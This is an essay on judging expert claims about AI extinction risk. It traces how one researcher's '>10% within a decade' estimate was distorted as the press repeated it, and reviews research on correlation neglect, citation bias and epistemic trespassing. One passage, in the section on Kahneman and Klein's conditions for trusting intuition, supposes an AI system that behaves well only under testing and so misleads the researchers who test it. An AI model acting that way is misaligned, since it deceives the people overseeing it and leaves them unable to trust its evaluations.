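This may not be a mistake. If four journalists all went to one expert, perhaps they had checked that she was the best person to ask, which would make them more like the trusting colleague discussed earlier than like reflectors. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with essays about a Swedish tax policy by students, who could not have checked anything, and gave every favourable essay the same six facts. Four essays citing different sources raised confidence by 12 points, and four citing the same source raised it by 11.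 In a further version, people had to identify the sources before giving their opinion, and confidence rose by 14 points with different sources and 11 with the same source. Each of these experiments used another 240 people.

The differences between the groups that read four articles were 2, 1 and 3 points, none of them statistically significant. Readers may still have discounted the repeated source somewhat. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the average difference at 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 either way, so the discount could have been as large as 5 of the roughly 14 points that four different sources added. It is safe to conclude that readers discounted the repeated source much less than they should have.

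The fourth experiment was an exception, in which participants did discount repetition when the question was about something a person could witness directly. Perhaps it is easier to see that someone repeating a witness's story was not at the scene than that someone citing an economist has no opinion of their own about the economy. If so, people are likely to mistake repeated extinction forecasts for independent ones, because nobody can witness the event and everyone who repeats a forecast sounds as though they have thought about it.

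The finding drew attention beyond psychology because of its implications for advice on subjects like vaccination and voting, as Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022), Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes offered a more charitable explanation. They suspected that readers in the original study couldn't tell whether the four experts were independent, since four economists might all use the same government statistics. In their experiments, the illusion appeared when the sources' independence was unclear. When they made it clear that the sources had separate data, people trusted four sources more than one source repeated.

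On this account, people mainly underrate independent opinions, because they rarely see proof of independence, rather than overrate repeated ones. Either error leads them to treat the two alike, and the remedy for both is to tell readers where each opinion came from.

### When people know the structure and still double-count

Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann removed this uncertainty in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for being closer. Four computers each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group of participants saw the four estimates directly. The other group saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with that of a different computer. The experimenters explained all this beforehand, so the second group could recover the four estimates with some arithmetic and had the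 same information as the first.

Suppose A's estimate is 100 and the other three are all 40. The best guess is the average of the four, which is 55. Participants in the second group would see 100, 70, 70 and 70. If they averaged these, they would answer 77.5, because each 70 is itself the average of 40 and A's 100, which raises the weight of A's estimate from a quarter to five-eighths.

Many participants made this error, though many others did not. Most of them could do the arithmetic, so Enke and Zimmermann concluded that the hard part was noticing the problem and thinking it through. People did much better when the experimenters simplified the task or drew attention to the separate estimates behind the reports.

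News about AI risk has the harder structure. A commentator who writes that experts are increasingly worried may have averaged Hubinger's estimate with a few others and some personal impressions. A reader who then averages several such commentators counts Hubinger's estimate more than once. Readers also lack the diagram that the participants in Bonn were given.

### A claim that grew by citation

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Steven Greenberg's 2009 study in the *BMJ*, suggests that repetition often goes unnoticed even in scientific journals, where it ought to be easier to detect than in newspapers because scientists cite their sources.

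Greenberg, a neurologist, examined a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles. He collected 242 papers that discussed the idea and mapped the 675 citations among them.

Very few of these papers had their own evidence. Of the ten early papers that reported relevant data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers came from the same laboratory and received about 94 per cent of the later citations to the ten. Scientists who learned of the question from the literature would hardly have known that the other six existed.

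Greenberg identified several ways in which the claim gained authority. Authors cited favourable data and left out unfavourable data, which he called citation bias. Review articles and other papers without new data cited the claim and were then cited themselves, which he called amplification. Later papers sometimes stated an earlier paper's hypothesis as fact, although nobody had done an experiment in between. He found the same practices in successful grant applications, so the claim's apparent support helped fund more research on it.

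He worked on the disease and favoured a different explanation of it, so he was not a neutral observer. The network shows that readers cannot rely on the number of papers that accept the claim to tell them how much evidence supports it, but it cannot show that the claim is false. To judge the claim, readers would have to go back to the ten papers with data and notice that the four favourable ones did not come from four separate laboratories.

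### The 10 per cent figure in the press

Hubinger's estimate went through a shorter version of the same process. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Hubinger begins by confirming what Coxon had written: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the next sentence he gives the number: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

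Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that he and his colleagues believed extinction was possible, but "I" when he gave a number, so the number was only his own. His post is good evidence for Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are afraid, because Hubinger knows many of those people and could have contradicted it. Coxon had not given an estimate, so the post does not corroborate an earlier one.

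Some of the first reports preserved all this. On 9 September Tom's Hardware kept the number, the speaker and the time limit. CBS News's *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also kept "more than" and attributed the estimate to one researcher. So did the headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, for Fox Business, although the browser-tab title differs. Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) followed a day later on Auton AI News, and The News International published *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) on the 16th. The table compares the post with the versions that changed it.

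| Version | Number | Speaker | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post, 9 September | More than 10% | Hubinger, personally | Within the next decade |
| Maxwell, headline and opening, 9 September | 10% | A researcher at Anthropic | Within ten years, "without proper safeguards" |
| McGreevy, browser title, 9 September | More than 10% | A "senior Anthropic official", who "admits" it | None |
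| Chen, headline, 10 September | 10% | Coxon | By 2030 |
| The News International, subheading, 16 September | More than 10% | Anthropic | None |
| Luckhurst, 19 November | 10% | AI executives | In the next decade |

The number changed least. Dropping "more than" makes a minimum look like a best guess, which understates Hubinger's view if he thinks the risk is 15 or 30 per cent. The omission doesn't affect whether he supports the target claim, which requires only 10 per cent.

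Changes to the time limit and the conditions did more damage. Coxon had written that people in the industry thought AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and Hubinger had said "within the next decade". The headline on Chen's article combines Coxon's name and date with Hubinger's number. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4 per cent a year. Chen's text attributes the estimate to Hubinger and gives the correct time limit, so anyone who read past the headline could have spotted the mistake.

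Maxwell's phrase "without proper safeguards" makes the estimate less alarming. If the risk were 10 per cent without safeguards and zero with them, and there were an even chance of having them, the overall risk would be 5 per cent. Hubinger's post doesn't include this condition. His figure presumably already accounts for the safeguards he expects, and he also writes in the post that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

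Reports changed the speaker more than any other detail, usually to someone with more authority. Chen's headline only swapped one researcher for another, but other reports attributed the estimate to a senior official, then to the company, then to executives of several companies. By using "admits", the Fox Business title also presents Hubinger's opinion as a fact that the company had been keeping quiet. The News International names Hubinger in the article but calls his estimate "Anthropic's admission" above it, although Anthropic had not issued an estimate.

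Luckhurst links her phrase "warnings by AI executives themselves" to a BBC report that Maxwell cites for the political reaction to Coxon's and Hubinger's comments, so the 10 per cent she attributes to executives is very probably Hubinger's. She had some basis for mentioning executives. Maxwell notes that Anthropic's leaders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan had called for more caution about the pace of development, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution". But Maxwell attributes no such estimate to any of them. Because the figure and these executives were both well known, it is easy to see how they became linked two months later.

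This could happen without any of the writers intending it. An editor with room for ten words will naturally drop "more than" and "personally", and will prefer an official to a researcher. But someone who read about Hubinger in September and about the executives in November could reasonably think that an Anthropic researcher had given an estimate and that several chief executives had then agreed with it.

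Gold argues that the estimate was already likely to mislead journalists before anyone altered it. Technical people often attach probabilities to their beliefs to compare and update them later, but most other people hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. He points out that Hubinger graduated from college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. This seems beside the point in a field where hardly anyone has much more experience. His observation about how people hear the number is more important, because it means that even an accurate quotation can mislead readers.

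Many appearances of the estimate were literal copies. On 10 September, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) appeared on the website of KPRC AM 950, a Texas radio station. The sites of Newsradio 600 KOGO in San Diego, News Radio 830 KHVH in Hawaii and 650 KENI in Alaska also carried it, with the same headline and summary. All four pages point to one original on iHeart's website. Someone searching for the news would have found stations in four states that seemed to agree.

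### Three in a million

People have had more time to repeat an older estimate of the risk of human extinction. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to go to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton gave no probability in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), but he recalled deciding that they must not build the bomb unless they could firmly conclude that this would not happen.

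The famous figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959, after interviewing Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and it was slightly less. So three in a million was the highest risk he would accept, as paraphrased by Buck from a conversation about events 17 years earlier.

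The surviving calculations do not contain the figure. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. They gave no probability, but they thought the argument was complex enough to make further work desirable.

H. C. Dudley revived Buck's story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Hans Bethe, who had found the flaws in Teller's original argument, replied in the same magazine the following year that ignition was impossible, so it was not a matter of probabilities. A version of the figure was still circulating in May 2025, when *The Guardian* reported a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark that AI companies calculate the chance of losing control of a system before they release it, as Compton had supposedly done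 for the bomb. The newspaper gave Compton's odds as slightly less than one in three million. That is about a ninth of three in one million, probably because someone swapped the one and the three.

The figure changed in much the same way as Hubinger's. People came to cite a limit as an estimate and a novelist's paraphrase as a physicist's calculation, and the number itself changed by a factor of nine. Someone who has seen it in several books and articles has still seen only one report of one conversation, and the person best placed to know thought it was wrong. Hubinger's estimate is easier to check, because he wrote it down himself and anyone can look it up.

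### Counting origins

The remedy in all these cases is to trace each report to its origin and count all reports with the same origin once. An origin is someone who had grounds for the claim besides another person's statement, such as an experiment, an observation or an argument they had worked through.

Counting origins instead of repetitions greatly shortens most lists of sources. The number in the table's six versions and on the four radio stations comes only from Hubinger's post. Their claim that people at AI companies are frightened has two origins, Coxon and Hubinger, who both knew this from experience. Greenberg's 242 papers trace back to ten with early data, and the favourable ones among those ten all came from one laboratory. The three-in-a-million figure comes only from Buck's interview.

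The copies have a little value. A second newspaper that checks the quotation makes it more certain that Hubinger wrote it, and a careful journalist might also find out why he believes it. But once the post is available, further reports of it add no evidence about the risk.

The origins of an estimate are often hidden. A reader can follow links from Luckhurst to the BBC and on to a post, but has no such trail from a researcher's estimate to the book the researcher read ten years ago or the conversation they had at lunch. People often don't know where they got an opinion. A reader who can't trace the origins of several estimates has to allow for the possibility that they are shared, and this possibility matters more than one might expect.

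Suppose a journalist asks nine people whether they accept the target claim, and all nine say yes. Each would say yes with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the nine formed their opinions independently, a reader who was 20 per cent confident in the claim should become more than 99.9 per cent confident. If they all took their opinion from one essay, the reader's confidence should rise to no more than 43 per cent.

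A reader who thinks these two possibilities equally likely should still arrive at 43 per cent, not a figure somewhere in the middle. Even if the claim were true, nine independent people would all say yes only about once in a hundred times, whereas nine people with one source would always agree. Their unanimity is therefore strong evidence that they share a source. Even a reader who began 99 per cent sure that the nine were independent should end up only 67 per cent sure of the claim.

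If seven had said yes and two had said no, the reader who was unsure whether they were independent should have become more than 99 per cent confident, because people who merely repeat the same essay do not disagree. All these numbers are illustrative, and the contrast would be less extreme in practice because real groups are seldom wholly independent or wholly dependent. The reader can draw this inference only if the journalist reports all nine answers. An article that quotes only the people who said yes will look unanimous whether or not they formed their opinions independently.

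## When expertise in one field counts in another

A person can form an opinion independently and still be a poor judge of the question. The 42 signatories of the Royal Society letter are eminent mathematicians, but extinction is not a mathematical question. Whether their training helps them with it depends on what the question requires and how well skills transfer between subjects. Psychologists have studied this kind of transfer for more than a century.

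### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Pauling is the leading example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018), which named the habit of judging questions in a field where one lacks the relevant evidence or skills.

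Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Trespassers may lack either or both. A statistician who gives an opinion on a drug without reading the trials has the skill but lacks the evidence. A surgeon may have read every trial and still lack the skill to tell a good one from a bad one.

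Trespassing is hard to notice when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls this a hybridized question. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. A geologist who confidently answers it from geology alone is trespassing, even though geology is clearly relevant.

Someone who realises they have trespassed has a reason to be less confident, even though they have learned nothing new about the question itself. Ballantyne considers three defences:

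- The other field has nothing useful to contribute. This is why an astronomer can dismiss astrology without learning to cast a horoscope.
- The trespasser's own evidence already settles the question.
- The trespasser's skills work just as well in the other field.

Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed. Outsiders are poor judges of whether a field is worthless, and if anyone had conclusive evidence, the specialists would probably have stopped arguing. People whose skills do transfer still lack the other field's evidence, and they usually have no record of good judgement there to show that the transfer worked. If a classical pianist who had never studied jazz claimed to play bebop, Ballantyne would want to hear the pianist play it before believing the claim.

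He does not want people to stay out of other fields altogether. They can investigate a question without holding a confident opinion about it, learn the other field properly, or work with someone who knows it. They can also make conditional claims. For example, a mathematician might say that if AI systems keep improving at the present rate, they will soon surpass people at mathematics, and leave others to judge whether the rate will last.

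Ballantyne's rule applies only to people who know they are trespassing. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that a good account should also explain what is wrong with trespassing unknowingly, and that the explanation should depend on the trespassers being experts. An engineer who lectures his family on politics does little harm, because nobody believes him on the strength of his degree. Trespassing does more harm when an audience extends the trust a person earned in one field to claims in another. The Royal Society letter carries this risk, since people noticed it largely because Fellows wrote it.

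### The case for outsiders

Several philosophers think Ballantyne is too suspicious. In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) points out that fields overlap, so competence in one often brings some competence in another. For example, a blood specialist can reasonably overrule a cancer specialist's plan for a bone marrow transplant if the patient's body cannot absorb enough food to survive it. Watson calls such people neighbours and thinks they deserve a welcome. Mathematicians are neighbours of researchers who design AI systems, because machine learning is built from linear algebra, probability and optimisation. Their expertise overlaps much less with that of people who study how governments handle emergencies.

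Watson also cites a scheme in which the drug company Eli Lilly posted online 21 problems that its chemists could not solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them, and one solver was a lawyer who worked on chemical patents. Likewise, *Friend or Foe?* (2024) argues that some important scientific discoveries would not have happened without trespassers. These are good reasons to let outsiders propose answers. But Eli Lilly's chemists could test a proposed solution, so a bad one did little harm. Nobody can test an outsider's estimate of extinction risk, so its value depends much more on who made it.

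The most relevant defence of outsiders comes from the early months of the Covid pandemic. Levy and Savulescu (2020), in *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, argued that people should defer to settled science, such as the evidence that vaccines work. The decision whether to impose a lockdown was different, because it involved economics, mental health, education and ethics as well as epidemiology, and specialists had not had time to test one another's conclusions. Levy and Savulescu thought that experts in other fields were obliged to question the policy, because a consensus becomes reliable only after many kinds of people have tried to find fault with it. They added that people in many disciplines are competent to criticise a model, since mathematical modelling is not unique to epidemiology.

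AI risk resembles the pandemic in May 2020 more than vaccine safety, so this argument gives mathematicians good reason to join the debate. But it mainly supports criticism that others can check, such as an objection to a step in someone's reasoning. Signing a general statement of concern doesn't provide such criticism.

Long experience in a field also teaches people whose opinions to take seriously and when to be cautious about dissenting. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but outsiders almost never have this know-how. A mathematician new to AI safety may follow every argument in a famous book without knowing which of them specialists gave up years ago.

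### What the experiments show about transfer

Ballantyne reviews extensive research suggesting that skills transfer mainly between similar tasks. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun. Some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. Knowing the principle helped because the new task was almost the same as the old one.

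Skills can also weaken gradually as the subject gets further from the expert's own field. Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution, from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best. Historians of other places and periods did less well, but still better than the students, because they too knew to ask who had written each document and why.

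Other skills fail to transfer even between tasks that look similar. Researchers in Brazil found that children who calculated accurately while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in such problems. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) conclude in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that people are less likely to transfer their skills successfully the further they move from their own field.

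Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis (2013) followed English sixth-formers through a year of study. Those taking mathematics became better at rejecting invalid inferences from abstract "if … then" statements than those taking English literature, though their reasoning still didn't match textbook logic. This is some evidence for the common view that mathematical training helps people notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, at least when the problem looks a little like mathematics.

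The evidence is less encouraging for reasoning about uncertainty. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' statistical reasoning about everyday problems, whereas training in chemistry improved none of the kinds of reasoning they tested. They suggested that chemists seldom have to deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects. Pure mathematicians deal with such causes even less. Even knowing statistical theory may not be enough. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked statistically sophisticated researchers, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic studies, the researchers chose badly because they followed their intuition instead of rules they certainly knew.

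These studies tested students and statisticians, and none examined how well research mathematicians assess arguments about AI. The results make it plausible that a mathematician would be unusually good at finding a gap in such an argument, noticing when a word changes meaning partway through, or keeping track of which claims depend on others. They give no reason to expect special skill at judging whether a company will honour its safety policy or whether engineers can make a shutdown system work. A mathematician can use Bayes' theorem to apply a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but the theorem doesn't determine which past technologies are similar to AI.

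A mathematician's habits could even be misleading when judging arguments about the future. A proof with ten correct steps is as certain as a proof with one. But if each of ten steps in an argument about the future is 90 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain is only 35 per cent likely. Someone used to proofs might therefore be too impressed by a long argument with no visible gap. They might also make the opposite mistake and reject an argument because of a gap that only makes its conclusion somewhat less likely.

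A mathematician's approval of an argument is stronger evidence when unsound arguments of that kind usually fail because of logical gaps rather than false premises. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of unsound arguments for a high risk contain a logical gap and the rest have a false factual premise. A mathematician rejects 80 per cent of the arguments with a gap but only 10 per cent of those with a false premise, and accepts 90 per cent of sound arguments. The mathematician then accepts an unsound argument with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.69, or about 1.3. A reader who gave the argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound would raise that to 57 per cent. If all unsound arguments had logical gaps, the ratio would be 4.5 and the reader would move to 82 per cent. Most disputes about AI risk seem to be about premises, such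 as whether a capable system would seek power, so the lower ratio is the better guide.

### Whether anyone is an expert on extinction from AI

It would be unfair to criticize mathematicians for judging a question outside their field if no one is an expert on that question. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein were surprised to agree on this, because Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying people like fire commanders who make good decisions very quickly.

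Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, using cues that researchers had not yet described in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasters do not meet both conditions, and Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the task itself, because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

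Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau of professions in which experience does and does not produce skill. Mathematicians are on the list of those in which it does, with astronomers, test pilots and chess masters. Intelligence analysts, whose work is closer to forecasting an AI catastrophe, are on the list of those in which it does not. Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists because they are skilled at only some parts of their jobs, and Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are like this. Each part of an extinction-risk estimate therefore needs to be examined separately. The table applies their conditions to the five steps from progress in mathematics to extinction.

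| Part of the question | Regularity | Feedback | People closest to expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI systems solve hard mathematical problems? | High | Quick, from checked proofs | Mathematicians |
| Can they also hack or do engineering? | Fairly high | Quick, from tests and real use | Security researchers and engineers |
| Will they act against human intentions? | Moderate for existing systems, unknown for stronger ones | Partial and sometimes misleading | AI safety researchers |
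| Will people fail to stop them? | Low | Slow, from few comparable cases | People who run or study institutions |
| Will everyone die? | Unknown | None | Nobody |

Feedback can make judgment worse in what Robin Hogarth called a wicked environment. His example was a physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but who was infecting them by examining their tongues with unwashed hands. AI safety researchers could face a similar problem in reverse if a system has learned to behave well only in tests. Each test it passed would make them more confident without making them better informed about how it behaves elsewhere.

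Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, and someone with a well-tested theory, like an astronomer tracking an asteroid, doesn't need to meet them. But nobody has such a theory for the last two steps, and an overall judgement like Hubinger's is the kind of estimate the conditions apply to. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people tend to be overconfident when their evidence is weak but consistent.

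No one has shown that they can reliably estimate the risk of extinction from AI, so in that sense there are no experts on it. Ballantyne's definition allows for a weaker kind of expert. He counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were wrong, and says that experts may know that a question in their field is still open. Someone who has studied the arguments, the behaviour of existing systems and the main objections is an expert in this weaker sense, and could responsibly give a wide range or decline to give a number.

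People disagree about who belongs to the field. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If AI safety researchers defined them, they could dismiss a sceptical economist as a trespasser, even though AI extinction risk is partly an economic question.

### Einstein's letter and the Oregon Petition

Two earlier appeals by scientists show how much it matters whether the signatories' expertise fits the claim. In July 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner visited Albert Einstein on Long Island to tell him that uranium might sustain a nuclear chain reaction. By Szilard's account, Einstein had not thought of it but understood at once. Szilard did most of the work on a letter to President Roosevelt, Einstein signed it, and the economist Alexander Sachs presented it to Roosevelt in October.

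Einstein could check the physics. The evidence came from experiments by Szilard and Enrico Fermi, but he would have noticed bad reasoning. He was much less able to check the politics. The letter ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and hinted that a German official's son had links to uranium research in Berlin. Einstein had worked in Berlin for many years and knew its physicists, but this gave him little insight into what the German government intended.

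The Oregon Petition began circulating in 1998. Its signatories declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic heating, and urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol on emissions. The organisers eventually listed 31,487 American signatories with at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific field, and said this training qualified the signatories to evaluate the evidence. About 10,000 were in the category for engineering and general science, and 39 were in climatology. Climatologists, atmospheric scientists and meteorologists together numbered about 500, less than 2 per cent of the total.

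Only someone who knows the evidence across a field can responsibly declare that none of it is convincing. Many signatories probably relied on an article that the organisers sent with the petition, formatted like the National Academy of Sciences' journal. The academy stated publicly that it had nothing to do with the petition. In 2001 *Scientific American* looked into 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science and identified 26. Of these, 11 still agreed with the petition and six would no longer sign it. Only three of the 11 had relevant expertise, and the other eight had signed after an informal evaluation.

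Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the academy, wrote the covering letter. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) mentions him as an example of how people with excellent credentials turn up on both sides of lasting disputes. Because Seitz was eminent too, an eminent name alone does not distinguish the petition from Einstein's letter.

The evidence available at the time is a better test of Einstein's letter and the petition than which of them turned out to be right. The letter was wrong about some things. It suggested that atomic bombs might be too heavy for aircraft, and Germany never came close to building one. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. But the letter was a sensible response to the experiments of 1939, and would have been even if a chain reaction in uranium had turned out to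 be impossible. The signatures of thousands of engineers, by contrast, would have been very weak evidence that the climate is insensitive to carbon dioxide, even if that had turned out to be true.

The letter's central claim was within Einstein's competence, while most of the petitioners had no special competence in the subject of their petition. The letter also distinguished between levels of certainty, describing a chain reaction in the near future as "almost certain" and a powerful bomb as "much less certain". It proposed regular contact between the government and physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore and money for experiments, so others could find out whether Einstein was mistaken before much depended on his being right. Roosevelt set up a committee, and the first grant was $6,000. The petitioners wanted the government to reject a treaty because they said the matter was clear. They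 were also contradicting an established field, and Levy thinks outsiders who do this are normally unreliable unless the field has a clearly bad record. Einstein was supporting specialists, since Szilard and Wigner both worked in nuclear physics.

### Mathematicians, developers and critics

The Royal Society letter resembles Einstein's in its subject matter, because the signatories began with recent results they were well placed to assess. It also does not contradict an established science, since informed people disagree widely about the risk. But many signatories are further from AI than Einstein was from nuclear physics, and "extreme concern" for civilisation does not distinguish what they know from what they fear. Declaring an emergency is also a bigger step than paying for some experiments. In the letter's favour, the signatories took their concern to a body whose Fellows include engineers,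 computer scientists and biologists, who could check the parts that mathematicians can't. The 500 later endorsers are more like the Oregon petitioners, because almost any mathematician could sign and a reader cannot tell what each one knows.

Gowers avoids epistemic trespassing better than most because he is investigating the question and holds no confident view of the answer. Saying he is no expert would not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that a witness in court cannot avoid trespassing just by adding that they aren't speaking as an expert. This seems right outside court too, since audiences remember the speaker's name but forget the disclaimer. Gowers agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians' training suits them to contribute to AI safety, which is plausible for work on its theoretical foundations, where other mathematicians can find mistakes.

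The same standard applies to the developers. Hubinger can judge how well researchers control today's systems and whether his company has a plan for stronger ones. But an extinction estimate also depends on how governments react to accidents, whether rival companies would agree to stop, and how well hospitals and food supplies hold up in a crisis. People don't learn about these by training language models. Developers who give one number for the whole sequence are largely judging matters outside their expertise, as Coxon did when he predicted what superhuman systems would do to society.

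Critics are strongest on other parts of the question. A linguist such as Bender can say a good deal about whether fluent text is a sign of understanding and how the phrase "artificial intelligence" shapes what people expect. This does not make her a better judge of whether an AI agent can break into a bank, which depends on what the agent does, not on whether it understands anything. A journalist can establish who paid for a claim, where a number came from and what a company left out of its announcement. This work can undercut a warning, but it cannot show that the risk is small. Ball went further by titling his article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. That is a forecast about the same five steps, and a science writer has had no better feedback on the last two than a mathematician or an AI developer.

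## How a non-specialist can judge an expert statement and how far to defer

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest in computer science, for their work on neural networks. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Three weeks later LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Most people cannot check either man's technical reasoning, and their qualifications are similar, so laypeople need another way to compare experts. They then have to decide how far to defer to an expert's opinion over their own.

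### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman compares a layperson judging experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

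Some statements in an expert's argument are exoteric (a layperson can check them), and others are esoteric (only specialists can). The case for extinction risk contains many exoteric statements. A layperson can form a reasonable view on whether competing companies will cut corners, though probably not on whether a training method gives an AI system lasting goals. When the important statements are esoteric, Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves most unanswered, the first probably knows more.

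To judge an expert statement, laypeople can use the layers of arguments and replies that Gowers described. They can ask whether a sceptic has an answer to the standard reply, and whether a believer has an answer to that. Gowers finds it disheartening when a climate denier repeats an argument whose rebuttal anyone could find in two seconds. He suspects that his own recorded conversation with Yudkowsky never appeared mainly because the arguments he offered were little better.

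However, this test favours whoever has spent longest on the question. Yudkowsky has had two decades to prepare his replies and would have them ready whether he was right or wrong. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show skill at debating. The test also requires an argument to assess, and Hubinger gave only an outline of one.

Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they might have disagreed, as the example of the guru's disciples showed. Goldman thinks that when experts are divided, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and formed their opinions more independently. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that a layperson who knows of no connection between two experts could assume there isn't one. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person.

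Counting experts on extinction risk mostly shows that neither side is a fringe. Two of the three Turing Award winners are deeply concerned and one isn't. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the September warning and the Pentagon rejected it. But people who seem to be taking sides may be answering different questions. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Peter Hall quotes security experts who argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Someone could hold that view whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.

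Appraisals by other experts include formal credentials. Goldman treats a degree or an accreditation as a kind of agreement, because established specialists award it to people who have mastered what they consider the basics of their field. A Turing Award is good evidence that someone understands neural networks. But no institution trains or certifies people to estimate the risk of extinction, so the prizes in this debate were all awarded for something else. Informal appraisals are hardly more useful. LeCun calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded", but a layperson can't learn anything from this without knowing whether LeCun is a good judge of Amodei.

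Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. When only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, he advises trusting the other more. This favours trusting the 42 mathematicians, but it doesn't help a reader choose between Hubinger and LeCun. Hubinger's employer was weeks away from a share offering that Axios said could value it at $2 trillion, and LeCun has his own new AI company, AMI Labs.

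It isn't even clear whether the warnings serve the companies' interests. Seymour called them a sales pitch, whereas LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". LeCun thinks the people who give the warnings are sincere but paranoid, and he blames effective altruism. Goldman worries most about biases of this kind, which a whole research community might share, because agreement among colleagues makes them harder to see. A layperson can't easily tell whether LeCun has found one. Someone could equally say that people who have devoted their careers to building AI share a reluctance to believe it is dangerous.

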